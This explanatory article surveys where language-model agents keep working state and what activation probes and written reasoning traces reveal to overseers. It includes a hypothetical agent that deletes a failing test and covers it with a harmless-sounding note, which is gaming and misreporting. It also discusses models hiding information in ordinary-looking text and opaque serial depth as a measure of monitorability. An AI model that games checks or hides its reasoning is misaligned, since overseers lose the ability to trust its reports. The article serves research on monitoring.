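# Where computational state lives when language model agents use scratchpads, files and tool outputs

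## What is the working state of a language model agent, and where can it be kept?

A language model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and performing the actions the model requests. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are the most familiar kind. When a user asks for a change to some software, the agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness, also known as the scaffold, is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and stores files.

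A long task can take hundreds of model calls, and the model keeps no memory between them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the scaffold therefore re-sends the whole conversation, including tool results, with every request. Anything the agent needs to continue must be kept either in that re-sent text or somewhere outside it.

In a constructed example, an agent has to rename a field from user_id to account_id in 40 files. It writes a five-step plan in plan.md: find the files that use the field; write a script to rename it; try the script on one file; run it on the rest, replacing every occurrence and testing after each file; and run the full test suite. It then writes rename.py, which records the number of finished files in progress.json so that it can resume if it stops. The script finishes 22 files, but a test fails on file 23 because that file reads messages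 from another company's system, which still uses the old name. The agent rewrites step 4 to leave names in incoming messages unchanged.

### One step of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a single step of Codex. The scaffold builds a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions, the current directory and the user's request. Software on the server turns this text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, which form either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold parses the call, executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends everything again. The old prompt is therefore an exact prefix of the new one. The loop stops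 when the model answers without calling a tool. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, examined Codex's open source code and report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose share the same core loop.

Generating each new token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network over its input that yields a probability for every possible next token. The network is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads that list and adds its own result to it. Attention is the part of a layer that lets one position draw on earlier ones. It compares the current position with a "key" for each earlier token and mixes in the corresponding "values" in proportion to the match. All the vectors the network computes, including the residual stream, are its activations. The keys and values of earlier tokens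 do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a recursion. If Sₖ is the token sequence after k passes and M is the network together with the choice of a token, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ appends the new token. A single pass can do only a limited amount of work, and a longer computation has to hand its intermediate results on through the sequence. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word before each reset.

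### A test for working state

An agent's working state is the information that, if changed, would change how the agent continues its task. Much of what the agent has read and written no longer affects what it does next, so it is not working state. We can test an item by changing it, holding everything else fixed, and comparing how the agent continues with and without the change. If someone changes the 22 in progress.json to 30, the script will skip eight files on its next start, so the number is working state. The script might also print the time it finished file 7, but that time is not working state if nothing reads it, because changing it would have no effect.

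Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so two runs of the test can diverge even when nothing has been altered. Levy and colleagues handle this in theory by counting the random seed as part of the input. In practice, an experimenter can fix the seed or compare many runs with and without the change. Copies are a bigger problem. Once the agent has written plan.md, step 4 is in both the file and the conversation that the scaffold re-sends, so altering only the file may have no effect. That result shows that the agent is relying on the other copy, not that step 4 is unused. The comparison also has to run long enough, since progress.json has no effect until the script next starts.

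A log records what happened, while a state holds what the next step requires. Levy and colleagues note that many different histories can lead to the same state. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. The terms 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 are enough to compute the next term, 42, but nobody can tell from them how the program arrived at them. The same text can be both log and state. The printed line about file 7 is only a log entry at first, but it also becomes part of the state if somebody writes a restart routine that reads it.

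An agent's transcript mixes the two. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, measured 857 sessions of coding agents and classed 21.8% of the input tokens as waste, mostly definitions of tools that the model never called (11.0%) and old tool results (8.7%). Mason then replayed recorded sessions and simulated 1.4 million removals of old material. The model later requested the removed content again in 0.0254% of cases. This rate probably understates how much of the content was in use, because the text was still in the model's context during the recorded sessions and the model could use it without requesting it again. A replay also cannot show what the model would have done without the text.

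### Four places

The network's weights are set during training and stay fixed during the task, so they cannot hold any information about its progress. The working state can be kept in four other places, which differ in how long they last, who can write to them and whether a person can read them.

Activations last for one forward pass, a fraction of a second. Only the network's own computation sets them, unless a researcher with access to the running model changes them. They are long lists of unlabelled numbers, one for each token at each layer, and nobody can read them directly.

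The key-value cache is the part of the activations that the server keeps. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives it a default lifetime of five minutes, renewed at each use, or an hour for a higher price. Microsoft typically clears idle caches on its Azure service within five to ten minutes, and offers an extended mode of up to 24 hours that moves the data to storage beside the graphics processors. Providers have a strong incentive to keep caches because little of the prompt changes from step to step. In the traces that *DualPath* (2026) examines, more than 95% of the context typically carries over from one round to the next, and the caches of long runs overflow ordinary memory onto solid-state disks. Neither the user nor the scaffold can edit an entry. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, therefore class the cache as implicit memory, because it has no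 read or write interface of its own, only the fixed access that attention provides. It contains arrays of numbers and, as OpenAI notes of its own cache, no tokens. When an entry expires, the server recomputes it from the text, which takes time but, according to Levy and colleagues, loses no information.

The context window is the token sequence that the model can attend to in a given call. The user, the scaffold, the tools and the model all add to it, and its contents last until the scaffold removes or replaces them. Most of it is plain text that anyone with the transcript can read. Bolin describes two exceptions in Codex. The server returns the model's reasoning to the user's machine as a readable summary and an encrypted block, which the scaffold cannot read but sends back with the next request. The server can also shorten a long conversation into a similar encrypted item.

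That shortening is called compaction. The scaffold replaces earlier context with something smaller, or drops it, so that the agent can continue. Repeated file reads, logs and edits can fill even a 200,000-token window, as *KVMem* (2026) observes. In the version of Codex that Tirmazi and colleagues studied, once the conversation passes a threshold, the scaffold prompts the model for a summary and replaces the history with it. Claude Code does much the same and then, according to Anthropic, re-reads up to five files. The agent usually keeps the full history on disk but no longer sends it to the model, because of the cost and delay. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising an 800,000-token history afresh with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes for each user query. Later compactions therefore start from earlier summaries, and anything a summary omits is unavailable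 to the model unless the agent retrieves it from elsewhere.

A summary can drop a surprising amount of information. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and stated in advance that later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list. The answers were little better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, did far better at the same size. Few coding tasks depend on 15,000 unrelated items, but a record of which of 40 files are finished is the same kind of information.

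External stores are everything outside the model and its context window that keeps state, such as files, databases and running processes. A file lasts until someone deletes it, and a process's memory lasts until the process ends. The agent writes to these stores through tools, but the user, a colleague or another program can also write to them. People can read most files easily, but they need special software to read the memory of a running process. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists open files, temporary variables, partial plans and checkpoints as typical contents. These are lost when the context resets unless the agent has saved them externally. Anthropic built an experimental coding system around such storage. One agent broke the specification into a task list, and a second implemented the tasks one by one and left files to carry the context into later sessions.

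Stored material reaches the model only through read-back, the step in which the scaffold places it in the context window again. According to *Memorix* (2026), ordinary workspace files enter the context only when the agent reads them. Mason adds that a second reading returns the file's current contents, rather than those from the first reading. The contents of external stores can also change while the model is idle, because a script can continue to modify files. An agent with tools therefore has carriers of state other than its tokens. Levy and colleagues call tokens the sole carrier of state between passes, which is true of a model generating text by itself.

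### The renaming task at three moments

| Place | The model is writing plan.md | rename.py is running, 22 files done | The agent has just rewritten step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Those of the pass that computes the plan's next token | None, since no forward pass is under way | Those of the pass that computes the next action |
| Key-value cache | Entries for the request and the steps so far | Idle on the server, and gone if the script outlasts the cache's lifetime | Entries for the old step 4, the failed test and the new step 4 |
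| Context window | The request and the steps so far | The plan and the script, as the model wrote them | The old step 4, the test output and the new step 4 |
| External stores | 40 unchanged files; no plan.md yet | plan.md, rename.py, progress.json at 22, and a process partway through its loop | plan.md with the new step 4; progress.json at 22; rename.py with the old rule |

At the first moment, the plan exists only as tokens and the numbers computed from them, and a crash of the scaffold could erase it. At the second, a loop counter determines which file changes next, in a process that the model has no contact with. At the third, the context window holds two versions of step 4, and only their order and the test output between them indicate which is current. The program on disk still follows the old rule, so if the agent restarted rename.py now, it would carry out a plan that it has already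 given up.

### Probes, and what they can reach

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many examples, saves the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token, labels each example, and fits a formula such as

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that converts the result to a probability. The label might be "working on step 4" or "about to edit the test instead of the code".

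A supervisor of the renaming agent could want such a signal because it may not be in the agent's text. Levy and colleagues collect studies in which a model's written reasoning left out factors that had influenced its answer. Suppose the agent responds to the failure on file 23 by deleting the test and writes a harmless sentence about tidying up. A probe on the forward passes that lead to the tool call might raise an alarm before the scaffold executes the call. However, the supervisor would need access to the running network. Tirmazi and colleagues note that agent developers often use models through hosted services and cannot change how the models run, which leaves probing mainly to model providers and people who run open models themselves.

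Even with full access, a probe reads only activations, and the plan does not stay in them. While rename.py is running, there are no activations to read. If a colleague edits plan.md during that time, no forward pass can reflect the edit until the agent rereads the file or learns of the change in some other way. Once both versions of step 4 are in the context window, a probe that detects "replace every occurrence" may be detecting either the plan the agent is following or just the old text.

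## Why can a long computation not stay inside one forward pass?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26, and the largest Gemma 3 model has 62. In one forward pass, each layer runs once, in order. A layer processes every token in the context in parallel, but it cannot use results from later layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, one pass can complete only a limited number of steps, however wide the layers are.

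Attention does not remove this limit. Layer 10 can draw on earlier tokens, but only on what layer 9 produced for them. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward along the text, but never back down, and this also holds for the vectors in the key-value cache. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that a transformer can return a late result to its early layers only by generating a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. A token holds much less information than the residual stream. In Gemma 3, a token is one choice out of 262,144, or 18 bits, while the residual stream of the 1B model holds 1,152 numbers at every position.

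### Swapping three cups

Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and the model reads a list of swaps: left and middle, middle and right, left and middle, middle and right. The order changes to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The model has to give the final order without writing anything first.

The simplest method is to apply one swap per layer. A network with 26 layers would then run out after 26 swaps.

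The model can do better by combining neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps together move the leftmost cup to the right-hand end, and so do the last two. One layer could work out both pairs at once and the next could join them, so four swaps take two layers. Eight swaps take three layers and 1,000 take ten. The number of layers still grows with the length of the list, so a fixed stack eventually runs out, but only on a much longer list.

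If the model writes down the order after every swap, each pass only has to find the latest order and the next swap, and apply that swap. Once the model has written "BCA", it no longer needs the earlier swaps and notes. A list of 1,000 swaps needs 1,000 notes, but no pass has to do more sequential work than the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. But the notes have to contain that result. In an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, models that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered immediately.

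Tracking three cups is too easy to prove the point. We can number the swaps 0 for left and middle, 1 for middle and right, and 2 for left and right, then alternately subtract and add the numbers along the list to find how far the row has shifted to the left. The example gives −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, a shift of two places. (An odd number of swaps also reverses the row.) Only the remainder after division by three matters, and a few layers can do this counting for a list of any length if the network's numerical precision grows slowly with the list. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, give a general version of this shortcut for three objects. For networks of that kind, the hardness results need at least five objects, for which nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

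### The complexity results

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much writing adds in general, based on the number of tokens the model may write before answering an input of length n.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
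| In proportion to n | At least every task for a machine with a fixed set of states, including five cups with their 120 orders |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The gains in the lower two rows come from a proof that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. The proof assumes a somewhat idealised transformer. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, its attention is divided evenly among the best-matching tokens and excludes the current one, and its normalisation step is slightly more flexible than usual. The upper limits do not depend on these changes to attention and normalisation.

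Li, Liu and colleagues instead assume fixed precision, with rounding after every addition, which is closer to how real hardware works. Without intermediate tokens, such a transformer can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰. For long enough inputs, it cannot tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T intermediate tokens, it can reproduce any circuit of T logic gates, because each token can record the output of one gate. With only about log n tokens for an input of length n, it still cannot solve problems outside AC⁰, because an AC⁰ circuit can try every possible text of that length in parallel.

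A fixed-precision transformer provably cannot track five cups, or even three, without writing intermediate tokens. The final order determines whether the number of swaps was odd, which such a transformer cannot compute. For the more precise transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal study, the result for five cups depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe this conjecture. These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do as inputs grow without limit, so we cannot use them to predict the length at which a particular model will fail, or whether training will find the right weights. A recent survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still places essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate tokens inside TC⁰.

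Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With the intermediate orders written out, even shallow networks did well. To test whether this was only because those networks received more information in training, the researchers trained others to predict the same intermediate orders without ever receiving them as input. These networks still could not solve the task well, so the benefit came from feeding the results back in.

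### How trained models track state

Li, Guo and Andreas studied what happens inside a single pass. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They then fine-tuned language models, mostly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. The models never received their own earlier answers as input.

The models combined rearrangements instead of applying them one by one, and most of the evidence pointed to the pairing method. In this method, the vector at a given position after layer l holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements. As this predicts, probes could accurately decode the current order for sequences about twice as long with each further layer. The researchers also used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. At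 deeper layers, they could leave more of the early positions unpatched and still recover the answer. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used pairing for the rest.

This makes it harder to read a plan out of activations. Halfway through the network's layers, the activations at a late position may encode only the net effect of a recent stretch of changes, not the current order of the cups. A probe trained to detect "the order is now BCA" would fail there, even though the network is tracking the cups correctly.

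The pairing method also weakens the depth argument in practice. Gemma 3 1B can read at most 32,768 tokens, so a list that fills its context would need no more than 15 rounds of pairing. If each round needed only one layer, the model's 26 layers would be enough for the whole list. Models learn to do much less than this. The Pythia models were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. The theorems matter more for problems that pairing is unlikely to solve. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is planning in a Markov decision process (a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty), which probably has no solution of logarithmic depth.

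Larger models have trouble with swaps too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by how a program changes its variables. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models could follow constants and variables that receive new values. Their accuracy dropped on longer sequences when a variable's new value depended on its old one, as in x = x + 5, and was near zero on the hardest problems, where variables exchange values. An agent that edits code has to follow the same kinds of changes. However, a wrong final answer alone does not show that the number of layers was the limit.

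### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a crude unit for this limit, because one layer can contain much more sequential work than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a step humans can interpret. They treat the whole generation as one circuit, with each pass's output wired into the next pass's input, and mark certain points as interpretable, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one such point to another without passing through a third.

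One function can have many circuits, so the definition of depth uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table would make any computation look shallow. Finding the minimum depth is usually infeasible, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function gives an upper bound.

A gate in these circuits handles at most two numbers. Adding n numbers therefore takes about log₂ n rounds, pairing them as with the cups. Each layer has to sum over the D numbers in an activation vector and over the T tokens in the context, so a transformer with L layers has a depth of

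O(L(log T + log D)),

which means that depth grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. For Gemma 3 1B the researchers' upper bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at the longest context. For Gemma 3 27B it is 11,662. These figures count elementary operations, not thoughts: a single sum over 1,152 numbers already contributes 11.

Some experimental models feed their final hidden vector straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If nobody can interpret those vectors, a thousand such steps make the unreadable stretch of computation a thousand times deeper.

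Memory that persists between calls can remove the bound altogether. If the renaming agent saved activation vectors instead of writing plan.md, its next session could load them, compute further and save the result, and later sessions could do the same. The chain of unreadable computation behind each saved item could be any length, so no formula in L, T and D can limit its depth. A limit based on the number of calls or writes is possible, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. Storing the plan as readable text avoids the problem because every session then starts from something a person can inspect.

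### Which steps count as interpretable?

The definition leaves this to whoever does the measuring. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and want developers to report the depth of their models. Under their rule, a token counts as a break in the opaque computation if

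- the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, such as text, code or images;
- developers have not since added outputs without such a meaning, for example hidden vectors or invented symbols; and
- developers have not retrained or rebuilt the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as stored activations.

For a standard transformer with activation vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, the resulting depth is roughly L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17), where the brackets mean rounding up. A more careful count for Gemma 3 1B gives a depth of at most 1,954. This is less than half the DeepMind figure for the same network because Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates and run more operations in parallel, so figures from the two methods are not comparable.

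An agent that keeps its notes in text, shortens its context to a written summary, or exchanges written messages with other agents has the same depth as a single pass. Computers that the agent uses through tools are outside the measured system, so when rename.py processes its 40 files, none of the script's steps count toward the depth. A low depth therefore limits what the model can work out unseen, but not how much sequential work the agent can do.

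Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning, including penalties for long reasoning, can make a model's written reasoning impossible for people to follow without changing the measured depth. They accept this limitation so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. The measure can also raise false alarms. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a normalisation routine adds 12,200 to the depth, although each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights.

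OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why measuring depth cannot replace direct tests of how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greater depth may have contributed to the difficulty, but the cause is unclear.

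### Short plans

The number of layers does not prevent a model from forming and using a short plan within one pass, without writing it out. To delete the failing test on file 23, for example, the renaming agent only needs to register the failure, recognise that the suite would pass without that test, and choose the command. Experiments are needed to determine whether probes can find such plans.

Training can change how much reasoning fits into one forward pass without changing the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues discuss earlier work that trained models to do in a single pass several steps they had previously written out. The network's depth stayed the same, but fewer of its steps appeared in the text.

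Longer plans have to pass through tokens, but the tokens don't have to mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text, and expect that enough fine-tuning could teach a model to do it.

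## What do an agent's written reasoning and notes store?

Before an agent acts, its model usually writes a reasoning trace, text in which it works towards the next action. It may also leave notes for later in its messages or in a file such as plan.md. This text serves as input to later forward passes and only has to contain what those passes need, though people tend to read it as an account of what the agent is doing and why.

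Levy and colleagues therefore distinguish reasoning tokens, which the network processes, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. A reader who treats the text as an explanation assumes that it is complete and that its words have the same meaning in the network's computation as they do for the reader. Both assumptions can fail, even for the program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. The program could compute two terms at a time and write down only the second, so half of them would never appear. Or it could add 10 to each term before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and still arrive at 42.

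Something similar can happen in language models. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. Some developers reward only the final answer, so nothing in that stage of training requires the trace to describe how the model reached it. But models first learn from human text, which may push them towards using words in their ordinary sense. The paper leaves open whether it does. Its argument is conceptual and it reports no experiments of its own, so it cannot show how often the ordinary reading of a trace is wrong. To find out what a trace stores, researchers have to change it and see what the model does next.

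### Written numbers as variables

A variable in a computer program is a named place that holds a value for later steps to use. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether written intermediate results work in the same way. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on two kinds of problem. In one, the model multiplies two numbers digit by digit, as children learn to do at school. In the other, it receives a grid of two-digit numbers and has to find the path from the top left to the bottom right with the largest sum, moving only right or down. If W(i, j) is the number in row i and column j, the best sum on reaching that cell is

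S(i, j) = max(S(i−1, j), S(i, j−1)) + W(i, j).

Each sum depends on the ones above it and to its left, so the model's written steps are simply a table of these sums.

Without written steps, the model began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, it was almost always right. The researchers then removed every word from the steps, so that "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" became "7*2 4 1". Models trained on these shortened steps did as well as those trained on the full ones, and sometimes better.

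The numbers could also be stored as vectors instead of ordinary digits. Zhu and colleagues replaced each intermediate result with a single special token that carried a vector, in which ten entries stood for each digit and a 1 marked its value. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. On grids of four rows and five columns, where the stored numbers are larger, accuracy fell by 9%. When they packed two neighbouring sums into one token, the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions between one token and the next, and probes almost never found the correct value in its activations if the value had more than two digits. This fits the limit on how much sequential work the model can do in one pass.

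To test whether the model used the stored values, the researchers changed one number in the written steps, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one example, the model was computing 8493 × 7. It had multiplied the last digit to get 21 and carried the 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471, the result that follows from a carry of 4, instead of 59451.

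Such changes carried through to the answer less often in multiplication than in the grid problems, most often because the model took a shortcut. While multiplying 7967 by 1000, the model had written a carry of 0, which the researchers changed to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave the original product, apparently because it copies a number that it has to multiply by 1. This carry looks just like the one in 8493 × 7, so a reader could not have told that only the latter affected the product without changing them both.

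Zhu and colleagues trained their model on traces in this format, so their results show that tokens can serve as variables, but not that they usually do in a general-purpose agent. The researchers note that in ordinary prose it is hard even to identify which tokens hold a result.

### Reasoning now or keeping old reasoning

An agent's surroundings can change while it works, unlike the numbers in a multiplication problem. To study this, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system with three log files and report.txt. Each file is either locked or unlocked and is in either /logs or /archive. The agent has to move every unlocked log file from /logs to /archive, leave locked files alone, and make sure report.txt is locked at the end. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn.

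The first message lists the lock status of every file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent receives the name of that file but not its new status. If beta.log starts unlocked, one flip locks it and a second unlocks it again. The agent can use a turn to check a file or work out the status from the history, which always contains enough information. An ordinary program that replays the history gets every lock right.

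The researchers used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before a command or give the command directly. This let them vary whether the model reasons on the current turn separately from how much of its earlier text stays in the prompt. The system's messages and the agent's commands stayed in the prompt in every condition. The table gives the violation rate, which is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in /logs that targeted a locked file.

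| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning; only commands kept | 22.8% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning each turn; only commands kept | 1.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning each turn; replies also kept | 2.3% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning each turn; replies and reasoning kept | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

In 8-turn episodes, reasoning before each command lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, even though the scaffold deleted the reasoning before the next turn. Keeping the reasoning lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding reductions were 10.4 and 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task correctly in 44% of episodes without reasoning and in 74–76% with it, so the agents did not avoid violations by doing less. Reasoning also reduced violations at every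 Qwen3 size tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Most of the benefit therefore came from working out the situation again on each turn, which the model could do because the list of events was always in its prompt. Old reasoning was more useful in longer episodes, with 16 turns and seven flips, where keeping it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping it also raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in 8-turn episodes from 53% to 65%, and that agent left report.txt locked more often. It seems to have saved work too, since Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was in the prompt and about 8,300 when it was not.

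Earlier text can partly replace current reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model give the next command without reasoning at 400 saved decision points. When they put the model's earlier replies and reasoning back into the prompt, violations fell from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of this drop came from moving fewer files. With its earlier text but no current reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved 24 unlocked log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned without that text.

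Old reasoning can also influence an agent without storing any useful fact. In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B its history as plain text, without the block in which it normally reasons. When the history contained only commands, the model mostly stopped reasoning, writing fewer than 20 characters before the command on 87% of turns. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the history cut the violation rate from 17.7% to 7.6%, largely because the model then continued to reason.

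### When a note goes out of date

A note becomes stale when a later event changes the situation it describes. To study this, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 points for each model at which the agent had correctly written that a particular log file was unlocked. They compared the agent's next command in two versions of the history. In one, nothing had happened to the file since the note. In the other, the latest message was a notice that the background job had flipped the file's lock, so the file was now locked and the note was wrong. The notes are the agent's visible replies, without the reasoning that came before them.

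| The agent moved the file (out of 75) | Qwen3-8B, note correct | Qwen3-8B, note stale | Qwen3.5-9B, note correct | Qwen3.5-9B, note stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, keeping the notes raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 10 to 31. This happened because a note that the file was unlocked made the model much more likely to move it, and a message that made the note wrong reduced this tendency only slightly (first column). Keeping the notes did not increase unsafe moves for Qwen3.5-9B, which made 17 with them and 20 without.

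Correct notes could prevent mistakes. At another 75 points per model, the agent had written that a file was locked, and it still was. Keeping the notes cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 19 to 3 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 10 to 0, so deleting all notes is not a good way to deal with stale ones.

Current reasoning made both models respond to the new event. Qwen3.5-9B made only one unsafe move, and it checked the file first in 36 of the 75 cases. Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves. In each of those 21 cases, the job had already flipped the same file earlier, and the model's reasoning contained the false conclusion that the file was unlocked. Eleven of the traces even included the observation that the job had flipped the file "again". The model seems to have confused the two announcements. In a fresh run, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 when the researchers labelled each announcement with the command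 it followed and added a sentence explaining that each line was a separate event. The labels did not clearly help without reasoning.

The researchers inserted most of the announcements into saved histories, including all those that led to the 21 errors, so the exact rates may not hold for events that arise naturally. Agents often face the underlying problem, though, as the renaming agent does with the two versions of step 4 in its context. The models' direct answers about the locks, and probes on Qwen3-8B's activations, also became less reliable after a flip.

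### The action follows the trace

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether reasoning helps simply because it gives the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it has to act. They took 400 saved prompts for each model and varied only the text before the command. With the model's own reasoning, the violation rate fell from 49% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. A row of dots with the same number of tokens made almost no difference. Reasoning the model had written in a different episode did not lower the rate either.

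The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a correct table of every file's location and lock status. The violation rate fell to 32% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for Qwen3.5-9B, still far higher than with the models' own reasoning. This suggests that reasoning does more than work out which files are locked. The total number of violations did not fall, because the models attempted many more moves. Qwen3-8B checked a file only 18 times, compared with 155 times when it had neither the table nor any reasoning, and it often moved files that the table listed as locked.

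The model's own reasoning also contains a decision about what to do. To test how much the next command depends on that decision, researchers made pairs of histories that were identical except that a log file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. They let the model reason about each history, then gave it the reasoning trace from the opposite one. With their own reasoning about the locked version, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B never moved the file. With the trace written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The same traces led to 45 and 41 moves when the file really was unlocked. Given these traces, the lock status correctly stated in the history made almost no difference to whether the model moved the file.

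Changing only the statements about the lock in the models' own traces, for example from "locked" to "unlocked", had far less effect. It changed whether the model moved the file in just one pair. One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion that the agent should not touch the file, and the agent left it where it was. The command seems to depend mainly on the conclusions and plan in the trace, not on the facts the model drew them from.

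Tests on the earlier replies that the agent kept as notes support the same conclusion. The researchers removed some sentences from these notes and had the models act without reasoning. Sentences that combined a lock status with an action, such as moving or checking a file, reduced violations more than sentences that gave only the lock status. The difference was clear for Qwen3.5-9B (8 violations versus 24 in 400 decisions) but not for Qwen3-8B (9 versus 14).

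The swap also worked on Qwen3-8B when the job had flipped the lock once and the model had to work out the current status. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped trace and in 4 with its own. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped trace and in 7 with its own. After a flip, this model's reasoning rarely led it to move the file, whether or not the file was locked, so there was little for the swap to change.

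In these tests, a person who read the trace could usually have predicted whether the agent would move the file, even when the trace was wrong, although Mouseli and Moayedi did not test a monitor. The trace was a better guide to the agent's actions than Levy and colleagues lead us to expect, but this does not show that it describes how the model reached its conclusion. The result also means that anyone who can alter an agent's reasoning can change what the agent does.

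Their environment is also very small, with four files and a few possible commands, and both models come from the same developer. The full list of events stayed in the prompt, so the models could always work out the locks again. Real agents often lose part of their history through compaction. A note may then be the only remaining record of a fact, which would make keeping notes more important and stale notes harder to detect.

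### A secret that was never written down

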